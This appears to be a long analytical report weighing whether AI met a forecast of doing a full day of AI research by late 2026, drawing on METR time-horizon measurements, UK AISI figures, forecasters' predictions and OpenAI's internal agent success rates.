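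He also warned against treating a time horizon as a share of work automated. A model whose time horizon doubles might need a person's help half as often, but each remaining failure is likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Estimating how much faster research would go requires records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves. Some tasks are not worth handing over unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are serious or hard to notice.

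### How well human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard exam questions are and how able students are from which students got which questions right. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI partly from which AIs solved it, then looked at how difficulty changed with the time a human needs.

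Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by hiding some of the task families and predicting the results on them. It did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

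This finding mainly changes how to read the history of the trend, because some of the apparent progress of the GPT-4 period may have required little improvement in ability. It matters less for an eight-hour time horizon, because most of the gain in accuracy came from AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the different methods gave nearly the same curves for the strongest AIs. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their direct estimates of AI ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons. METR's figures therefore seem to rank models well even where the conversion into minutes is doubtful.

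The same problem could arise with longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rose between, say, 20 and 60 hours, a small improvement in a model could hugely lengthen its time horizon, whereas a steep rise in difficulty might make time horizons stall while models kept getting better. Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason to assume that new, longer tasks would follow the existing line.

Other evidence supports the general link between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is. *BRIDGE* (2026), which also used METR's data, found that a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. This is compatible with the October result, since a strong overall trend can include a flat stretch. The link was weaker on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where predicted times accounted for 45% of the variation in people's actual times.

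The time a task takes people may be a poor guide to AI success outside technical tasks of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian noted that METR found a low correlation between the two on tasks that involve understanding video, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a weak predictor across a wide range of economically useful work. In one exception within software, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success at them, although price should roughly reflect the hours needed. Kwa said he still did not know why.

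### How far errors in human times could move the result

METR's formula treats the length of each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong reanalysis from 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption and calculated how uncertainty in task lengths affects the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but time horizons were much less stable. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

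With an error of that size, a model with a measured time horizon of 12 hours could have a true one anywhere from 5.2 to 27.6 hours. A model would need a measured time horizon above 18.4 hours for its true one to exceed eight hours even after the largest downward correction. METR doesn't trust the suite's measurements beyond 16 hours, so no reliable measurement from Time Horizon 1.1 could rule out a true time horizon below eight hours.

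METR may also underestimate how long tasks take, because it discards failed attempts. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. Accounting for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28–47%, which would turn a 12-hour time horizon into one of roughly 15 to 18 hours. This would partly offset the overestimate that Barry suspects in the lengths of METR's longest tasks. Neither correction is settled enough to apply to the published figures.

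Doubling times are more stable because they depend only on ratios. If every task took twice as long as METR thought, every model's time horizon would double, but the ratios between models would stay the same. This doesn't hold if the error changes with task length. Kwa credited his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025. ErnestScribbler raised the related possibility that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but did not have the data to test it.

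An error of a factor of 2.3 equals about 1.2 doublings. METR found a doubling time of about 131 days on Time Horizon 1.1 for models released since 2023. At that pace, such an error would move the date when AI reached an eight-hour time horizon by about five months in either direction.

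## What the trends of January 2026 implied

When Dalrymple spoke to the Guardian, the longest time horizon METR had published was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. That was less than one doubling short of eight hours, and time horizons had been doubling about every seven months or faster. If that trend continued, AI would complete eight-hour tasks at a 50% success rate well before the end of 2026, which would meet the benchmark reading of his forecast. At an 80% success rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in 2027 or 2028.

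### Two estimates of the pace

The seven-month figure came from METR's original paper. Kwa, West and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date, from GPT-2 in 2019 (two seconds) to o3 in 2025 (110 minutes). A straight line fitted the points well and gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

But o3 was further above the trend line than chance would plausibly explain, which suggested that progress had sped up in 2024. The seven newest models on their own gave a doubling time of about four months, but Kwa, West and colleagues had little confidence in a figure based on so few models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave it some support, because other tests of software and reasoning suggested that four months was probably not an outlier.

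The evidence was still mixed at the turn of the year. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* put the time horizon of an OpenAI model released in November 2025 at 2 hours and 42 minutes, between the predictions of the two trends and compatible with either. Opus 4.5 came out days later and scored much higher. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa wrote that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. That works out to a doubling every three and a half months.

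### Projecting the 50% time horizon

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the projection is:

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

- H is the projected time horizon.
- H₀ is the starting time horizon, here 4.8 hours.
- m is the number of months since the starting model's release.
- d is the doubling time in months.

Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, about 13 months before the end of 2026. Over that time, 4.8 hours would grow to about 17 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 46 hours if it doubled every four. It would reach eight hours in about five months at the slower pace and three at the faster one.

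This left a lot of room for error. Even if progress had slowed to one doubling every 18 months, the best model would still have reached eight hours by the end of the year. METR had also not yet published results for Gemini 3 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were already out, so the true starting point may have been higher.

Opus 4.5's time horizon may also have been lower than METR's estimate, which had a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. From the bottom of that range, the four-month trend still reaches eight hours in August 2026, but the seven-month trend reaches only 6.6 hours by the end of the year. Measured at a 50% success rate, the forecast would therefore have failed if Opus 4.5 was much weaker than estimated and progress also followed the slower trend.

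A crude count suggested that AI was already close to the level Dalrymple forecast. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model had solved about half of METR's 4-to-16-hour tasks. Oddly, it had solved only a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which were mostly cybersecurity problems. Neither fraction is very reliable, because there were so few tasks at these lengths.

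METR's update of 29 January, a few weeks after the interview, supported the faster trend. Using an enlarged set of tasks, METR raised its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes. It estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161. Extending that trend gives a time horizon of about 43 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of 29 to 69. The doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days, which gives about 120 hours by the same date.

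Some of this apparent speed came from the change of tasks. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the added tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. For the whole period since 2019, METR's estimate of the doubling time stayed at 196 days, about six and a half months.

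Kwa, West and colleagues thought that training models to work as agents, and eventually automating AI R&D, would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. Much of the recent progress had coincided with heavy spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets a score for each attempt. Reinforcement learning had started as a small share of companies' computing budgets, and spending on it could not keep growing as quickly once it became a large share.

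Kwa also mentioned the argument that each doubling should eventually take less time, because an AI that could do any task would have an infinite time horizon. This would affect forecasts for 2030 much more than forecasts for December 2026. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the slower projection would rise from 17 hours to 19 and the faster one from 46 to 64.

### The same projection at 80%

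METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its horizon at 50% and slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR attributed the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to an unusually flat success curve.

Starting from the better figure of 32 minutes, AI needed 3.9 doublings to reach eight hours.

| Success rate | Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches eight hours | At the end of 2026 |
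| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.8 hours | 7 months | Late April 2026 | 17 hours |
| 50% | 4.8 hours | 4 months | Late February 2026 | 46 hours |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 7 months | About March 2028 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 4 months | About March 2027 | 5 hours |

Starting from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes instead would delay the 80% dates by one or two months.

Over the long run, the 80% time horizon grew at about the same rate as the 50% time horizon. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) used METR's data from February 2019 to November 2025 and found that the 80% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months, with a range of 6.0 to 7.8 months. But just before the forecast, it rose only from 26 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 32 minutes in November. To reach eight hours by the end of 2026, it would have had to double every 3.3 months. The 89-day doubling time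 in METR's January update was fast enough, but it was for the 50% time horizon.

The starting point could also be wrong. If the true figure was 64 minutes, the highest value consistent with Barry's alternative curves, the four-month trend would reach eight hours in November 2026, just in time to meet the forecast. The seven-month trend would still not get there until the summer of 2027.

In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR had projected a 50% time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It made the projection to check whether OpenAI might soon have a dangerous model, and deliberately aimed high. It used a result near the top of its simulated range and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similar models internally before release.

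METR expected the 80% time horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or a little over three hours. Agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for an unfamiliar board game. Even under METR's aggressive projection, AI would pass eight hours by the spring at a 50% success rate but not at 80%.

### The UK AI Security Institute's slower figures

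Press coverage reported the forecast alongside figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. According to the summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models could complete software tasks that would take an expert over an hour, and performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If task length started at one hour in December 2025 and doubled every eight months, it would reach a full eight-hour day in December 2027, so the figures seemed to imply a date a year later than Dalrymple's.

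But the two figures describe different kinds of work. The eight-month doubling time applies to the length of cybersecurity tasks, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made clearer by referring to "some cyber tasks". AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The hour-long software tasks came from separate tests, for which AISI gave no doubling time. The best models completed those tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025.

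Models reached one-hour cyber tasks in mid-2025, and counting from then moves the projected date for eight-hour tasks earlier, to mid-2027. With a doubling time of eight months, the projection for the end of 2026 is nearly five hours. Even this was probably too slow, because AISI described eight months as an estimated upper bound on the doubling time. AISI also told readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

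In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate, calculating that the 80% cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The change may partly reflect the later starting date, since the chart in the December report went back to early 2023. AISI also used METR's data for the same period, including some models released after the forecast, and found that the 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months. The two organisations therefore agreed much more closely about the recent pace than the December report suggested.

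Their dates for an 80% success rate were also roughly the same. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% cyber time horizon of 16 minutes. If that doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches eight hours around September 2027, about six months later than the faster projection from METR's data. AISI's figure is probably low, because AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. METR had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million, although it found only modest gains beyond five million.

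### What forecasters expected

On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours, and her 20th was 15 hours, nearly twice the horizon required by the benchmark reading of Dalrymple's forecast.

Cotra later explained on Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she had raised her median to 24 because the pace might have picked up. She soon came to think that forecast was too low, and she raised it in March.

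An informal poll of METR staff gave similar numbers. On average, they saw a 68% chance that the 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which implies a median slightly above 20 hours. METR had not yet published its result for Opus 4.5, so the staff were forecasting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes. Reaching 20 hours by the end of 2026 required a doubling about every four and a half months. Only 12 people answered the question about 16 hours, and only 10 answered the one about 32. Both questions assumed that METR would still be able to report a comparable figure, which the staff thought only about 60% likely.

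These forecasts are weaker support for Dalrymple than their agreement suggests. Cotra and METR's staff were extrapolating from the same chart that he had probably used, so a flaw in METR's tasks would have misled all of them. Cotra had also overestimated AI's progress in 2025 on almost every benchmark she forecast, but underestimated AI companies' revenue, which suggests that benchmark scores were an imperfect guide to how useful AI would be.

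### Which readings were bold

Read as a claim about benchmarks, the forecast was cautious at a 50% success rate. Both trends reached eight hours between February and April, so a forecast of late 2026 left room for several months of delay. The forecast was bold at an 80% success rate, because it required faster progress than either trend implied.

If Dalrymple was extrapolating METR's chart, his date is oddly late for a 50% time horizon of eight hours. The chart implied a horizon of 17 to 46 hours by the end of 2026, or roughly two to six working days. He may have left himself a margin, or he may have had a harder standard in mind, such as greater reliability or real research instead of test tasks. Dividing the projected horizon by two to six to account for a harder standard would give about one working day by late 2026.

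The delegated-work reading depends on the size of that discount, which can be roughly estimated from METR's own software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff. Converted into staff time, 17 hours becomes one to three and a half hours, and 46 hours becomes two and a half to nine. The forecast would then come true only on the faster trend and with a ratio near the bottom of the range. This makes the forecast fairly bold on this reading, though the conversion may be too harsh for a new experiment.

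In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR also cautioned that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems were making catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. A research assignment is usually better defined than organising a party, but it can go wrong in ways that no automatic test catches.

The forecast was even bolder if it meant a whole day's work, and no trend could support it, because nobody had measured one for choosing experiments or judging their results. Even the routine parts of a day could be a problem, because METR had found that time horizons for using software by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Closing that gap would take 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or at least 21 months at four months per doubling. An agent can avoid some of this visual work by using a command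 line.

Cotra's forecasts also suggest few informed people would have counted on the whole-day reading being met. She was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue from scratch by the end of 2026. She gave near-full automation of AI R&D a 10% chance, and thought progress would basically stop if a company tried it in January. Near-full automation is much harder than what the whole-day reading requires, so her 10% is best treated as a minimum for that reading.

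The volume reading was hardly a prediction at all, since agents had probably met it before Dalrymple spoke.

His claim that AI progress would accelerate further went beyond what any of the trends implied. Time horizons could have kept doubling every four months all year without any new acceleration, because a constant doubling time is steady exponential growth. Cotra expected the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, almost the same pace as its recent 15.5 points a year.

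METR thought agents were unlikely to make researchers more than ten times faster by April 2026, because in some areas reviewing and correcting an AI's code would take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR considered only this extreme case, so its view was compatible with a twofold or threefold labour uplift, and with the smaller overall acceleration that might follow.

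## Benchmark results during 2026

Judged by benchmarks, AI probably met the forecast at a 50% success rate in February 2026, ten months before the deadline, and stronger models later in the year removed most of the remaining doubt. It is much less clear whether AI met the forecast at an 80% success rate, since projecting from February's results gives a date between August 2026 and January 2027.

### Claude Opus 4.6

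Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR added the model to its public list on 20 February. METR first estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from six hours to nearly 98, as Aigazine reported. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

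A coding error had flattened METR's success curves. When choosing the best-fitting curve, the code penalized each candidate based on the square of its slope, so it chose a steep curve over a shallow one only if the steep curve fit the data noticeably better.

The penalty lengthened the 50% time horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, according to Barry's March analysis for METR. It also tended to shorten 80% time horizons, so the correction that shortened Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by two and a half hours probably lengthened its 80% time horizon slightly.

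The corrected interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, still includes eight hours. If the lower half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was roughly an 83% chance that the true figure was above eight hours. That calculation assumes METR's task lengths are accurate. Barry's tentative correction for errors in them, a cut of around 30%, would put Opus 4.6 at 8.4 hours and make the odds only slightly better than even. ErnestScribbler's allowance for failed human attempts raises the estimate again. February is the most likely date for the 50% version.

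### Day-long tasks in machine learning

The average over METR's whole suite hides a much bigger jump on the tasks that most resemble AI R&D. These are the five eight-hour tasks from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 already passed one of the five on every attempt. METR's comparison of the two models shows what happened on the other four:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a small language model as a chatbot, using reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
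| Get a language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a language model with a damaged embedding layer | 50% | 100% |

(The embedding layer is the part of a model that turns pieces of text into numbers.)

The average success rate on these four tasks rose from 25% to over 95% between two models released ten weeks apart. If "a full day of research and development" means an eight-hour machine learning benchmark task, it is reasonable to say that AI met the forecast in February, at an 80% success rate as well as at 50%.

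This is the best benchmark evidence from early 2026 for Dalrymple's forecast, but it comes from very few tasks, all of them public optimisation tasks, a type that seemed to suit Opus 4.6. The model was reliable on only four of the 19 day-long tasks that Cotra counted, and, like Opus 4.5, it failed every attempt at one of the public HCAST tasks.

### Cotra's March revision

On 5 March Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her January forecasts for software, including the 24-hour time horizon, already felt "much too conservative". She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at the recent pace. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

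Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months. That was roughly the pace of 2025, so the new forecast depended only on the faster of the two trends visible in January being the right one, without any further acceleration.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She relied more on the number of day-long tasks that Opus 4.6 could solve at least sometimes, and on demonstrations outside METR's suite. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had moved a very large game to a new platform. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. The results had flaws, but were better than most people expected and than a simple reading of the agents' time horizons would have suggested.

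Cotra also doubted that time horizons would mean much beyond a few weeks. An hour of debugging can't usefully be divided between several people, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but whoever writes the game's rules often needs to know how the graphics work. A month-long project divides fairly naturally, and may even go better when divided. Cotra suspected that many of the longest software projects were really collections of shorter tasks, like METR's 1,000 maths problems.

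If Cotra is right, a working day is a good length for the forecast, because it is long enough for an agent to lose track of what it is doing but short enough that the work has to be coherent. A time horizon of 100 hours might also be less of an advance over eight hours than it appears. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much bigger projects by having some copies plan the work and others carry it out. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

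### Software that is cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argued in the spring that agents were much further ahead than METR's figures implied on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. He put the 50% time horizon of public models on these tasks at between a month and several years, assuming that the agents could spend about as much as a person would cost.

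That is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite. Greenblatt had previously expected a gap of about four times, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible. Twenty times 12 hours is 240 hours, or six working weeks.

When work is easy to check, companies can train models on it automatically, and agents can test and correct their own work as they go. Greenblatt thought that on these tasks, each doubling of the length agents could handle was already easier than the last, because there is no obvious length at which an agent that keeps fixing its mistakes must fail.

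Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he estimated would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One program came close to matching or beating a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions, much of which he could reuse, and occasionally had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

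His results on research were more modest, and they matter more for the forecast. When he asked agents to improve something in AI R&D that people had already optimised well, the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time making small adjustments or waiting for experiments to finish. On fairly straightforward AI safety projects, his system could do pieces of work that would take an unassisted person a day to a few weeks. The main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement, which he often made up for by having them do far more low-value work than a person would.

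So by March, agents had done more than a day's worth of AI R&D for at least one researcher on some projects. This does not settle the delegated-work reading, because Greenblatt chose the projects, built special software to coordinate the agents and sometimes stepped in. A handful of projects is also too few to estimate a success rate.

He also did not think that much of AI R&D was easy to check. Agents can rely on easy checks to build internal tools, or to write a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification. But research at AI companies usually needs either expensive experiments or a fair amount of judgement to choose the idea and interpret the result. In the invented working day, the researcher can check in minutes whether her program has removed the duplicates, but to learn whether removing them helps, she has to train two models and decide whether the difference between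 them is meaningful.

Greenblatt also thought time horizons were two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies than on METR's suite. An eight-hour time horizon on company work would then correspond to 16 to 24 hours on METR's tasks. If time horizons doubled every four months from Opus 4.6 onward, AI would reach that level between late March and early June 2026. This discount is much smaller than the factor of 5 to 18 implied by the fixes to METR's own software. If Greenblatt's is closer to the truth, agents could have met the delegated-work reading of the forecast at a 50% success rate by the middle of the year.

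### Beyond the old test suite

By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Most of the tasks it used to calculate its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the enlarged January suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed so much of it that METR could barely use it to tell them apart.

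On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached the limit of the suite, and introduced its warning about measurements above 16 hours. This imprecision matters much less for the forecast than for the trend. It's hard to tell whether a model at the limit has a time horizon of 16 hours or 40, but either is at least twice the eight hours that the 50% version requires. Only an error in the human times about as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered would bring 16 hours below that threshold.

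METR also fell behind the companies' releases. It later listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models that still had no time horizon.

In their update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), somewhat shorter than METR's January estimate of 131 days. Performance on tasks that a program can check was still improving exponentially and showed no sign of having levelled off after the jump in February.

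The much longer tasks in the update should make high time horizons easier to measure, but the lengths of the tasks remain uncertain. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. Timing one skilled person on a single 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks, which would explain why METR relies on estimates. Changing the task suite can also shift the measured time horizons by itself. When METR (2026) last changed suites, in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide.

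The 50% version of the forecast no longer depends on such details. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon had doubled every 3.6 to 4 months, the best model would have had a horizon of about 68 to 82 hours by early December. Dividing the lower figure by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 still leaves about 30 hours. Only a flaw in METR's method far bigger than any its critics have proposed would reduce that to a single working day.

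### Eight hours at an 80% success rate

The 80% time horizon was much further from eight hours. Opus 4.6's was 70 minutes, so AI needed nearly 2.8 more doublings to get there. METR says that 50% and 80% time horizons have followed very similar trends, so the doubling time for one is a reasonable guide to the other.

| Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4 months |
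| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 minutes, from METR's standard curve | Early December 2026 | Early January 2027 |
| 140 minutes, from the most favourable alternative curve | Mid-August 2026 | Early September 2026 |

The standard curve puts the date almost exactly on Dalrymple's deadline, and changing the doubling time by less than two weeks can move it from one side to the other. The alternative curves METR tried mostly give higher 80% time horizons, and Barry thought correcting for errors in task lengths might add another 20%. Both adjustments make it more likely that AI reached eight hours before the end of the year.

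AI has probably just passed, or will soon pass, an 80% time horizon of eight hours. But these dates are projected from a February model rather than measured on the newest models, and they cannot show that AI met the stricter version of the forecast. In January the same calculation gave March 2027 at the earliest, so the results during 2026 came closer to Dalrymple's forecast than earlier trends had implied.

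The kind of task also matters a lot. For software that is easy to check, Greenblatt expected even the 90% time horizon to be hours to days by the end of 2026. An agent could therefore be dependable for a full day of that work while still failing more than a fifth of METR's day-long tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot, run in the autumn, that compared how much two models helped people with a day of AI R&D. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's later model Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times faster. This speedup is relative to people who already had a strong model. The pilot did not measure how far Fable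 5 would have got without a person working beside it, so the result can't be used as an 80% time horizon.

### Tests of judgement

The November update also included work that no program can score, which is relevant to the whole-day reading of the forecast. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

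The benchmark reading leaves out work such as designing an evaluation. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, think of a task that requires it, and anticipate how an agent might get a high score without having it. Mistakes may not show up until someone has spent weeks building the test. The researcher in the invented working day faces a smaller version of the same problem when she decides which experiment to run next.

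METR nonetheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is probably compatible with the finding that none of the designs was useful. The rating places a model's general standard of work close to METR's threshold, while a useful design is one that a researcher would want to use. A borderline design could have a sensible central idea and still need so much repair that METR's staff would rather start again.

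On that interpretation, the models improved a lot in a year but still could not do this part of a researcher's job. The result might slightly understate their ability, because METR's staff design evaluations professionally and human researchers also discard many of their own ideas. A fair comparison would need designs from people given the same instructions and time.

The other judgement task, scoring the quality of philosophical arguments, does have a human comparison, and models did worse than people. The task is further from the daily work of AI R&D than designing an evaluation, but a researcher often has to decide whether an argument holds up before any experiment can test it.

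In September, METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 on a similar pair of abilities before the model's release. One of the five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments with ratings. Speedrun results are measured by time, whereas the ratings depend on people's opinions. Companies can easily use reinforcement learning to improve a model at the first kind of task, but the method is much harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as when a researcher picks a new direction.

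This may be why judgement has improved more slowly. Greenblatt also found that judgement had improved more slowly in the models he used in the spring. He guessed that it depended mainly on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and thought pretraining advanced two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. There are few of them, grading takes expert time, and graders may disagree. A doubling time for judgement like the one for software is therefore unlikely to appear soon.

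A November test of ordinary office research gave a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where the work is mostly collecting data on AI and writing about it. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of benchmarks. The models could still have done many of the tasks passably, so the result does not rule out a 50% success rate under a more lenient grader, but it does count against the whole-day reading.

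## What agents complete in real research at AI companies

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed about a third of the research tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, without human help. The delegated-work reading of Dalrymple's forecast requires at least half, so the agents had probably not met it by then, though they were improving fast enough to meet it in early 2027. They seem to have comfortably met the volume reading. People still did most of the choosing and judging, which counts against the whole-day reading.

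The October figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. It followed *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September. Records like these are closer than any benchmark to what Dalrymple described in November 2025, but they are harder to interpret because each company chooses its own definitions and outsiders can't inspect the work.

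### How OpenAI estimated length and success

OpenAI sorted the tasks its researchers gave to agents by how long it estimated a human would take, without timing people doing them. According to the September report, a second AI agent, called an "agentic classifier", then examined the record of each working session and judged whether the first agent had succeeded. OpenAI used only tasks for which it could find out what had really happened, and excluded those where the classifier was unsure. It also left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

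These choices could bias the results in either direction. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier than average, because an agent can often check its own work, so excluding unclear ones may make agents look more capable than they are. But a researcher might step in because she has changed her mind or is impatient, and the agent then loses credit for a task it would have finished.

The length estimates are rough too. If they are no more accurate than METR's, some tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group might take only an hour or two, and others two days or more.

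OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the success rates in the two reports are not directly comparable. The November report's comparison of March and October uses the updated method for both months.

### Success on day-long tasks

The first two rows below are success rates without human intervention for two groups of tasks, from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other rows are estimates from fitting a METR-style logistic curve to each month's two rates, treating every task's length as the midpoint of its group on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

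| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks of two to four human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated success at exactly eight hours | 10% | 30% |
| Estimated 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve of this kind can always fit two points exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The 80% estimates are especially weak because they rely on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group.

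Even so, on the delegated-work reading, agents' success rate on eight-hour tasks was fairly clearly below 50%. These tasks are at the upper end of the longer group, so agents probably did worse on them than the group's average of 35%. For the true rate to be 50%, OpenAI would need to have misjudged a large share of the outcomes or underestimated human times by a factor of more than three.

Agents came much closer to meeting the forecast during the year. If the odds of success keep growing at the rate between March and October, agents will be able to complete about 46% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by the end of December and half of them by late January 2027. They would reach 50% on tasks of exactly eight hours about a month later. If the percentages grow in a straight line instead, agents would reach 50% on the whole four-to-eight-hour group in early March. On this evidence, the forecast misses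 its deadline by a few months. However, the evidence comes from one company, and errors in the measure could move the date by at least that much.

### Easy and hard kinds of work

The averages combine very different jobs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the inference work as complex.

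The gap makes sense because an agent watching a training run mostly has to notice when a number looks wrong, and a person can tell it in advance which numbers to watch. Model-serving code has to be correct and very fast on expensive hardware shared by thousands of users, and a change that works in a small test may fail under real traffic. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which would explain part of the difference.

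In the hypothetical working day, agents could therefore probably watch the run reliably for the hour it requires. Their reliability on the three hours of coding is harder to judge, because a program that removes duplicates is much simpler than a serving system.

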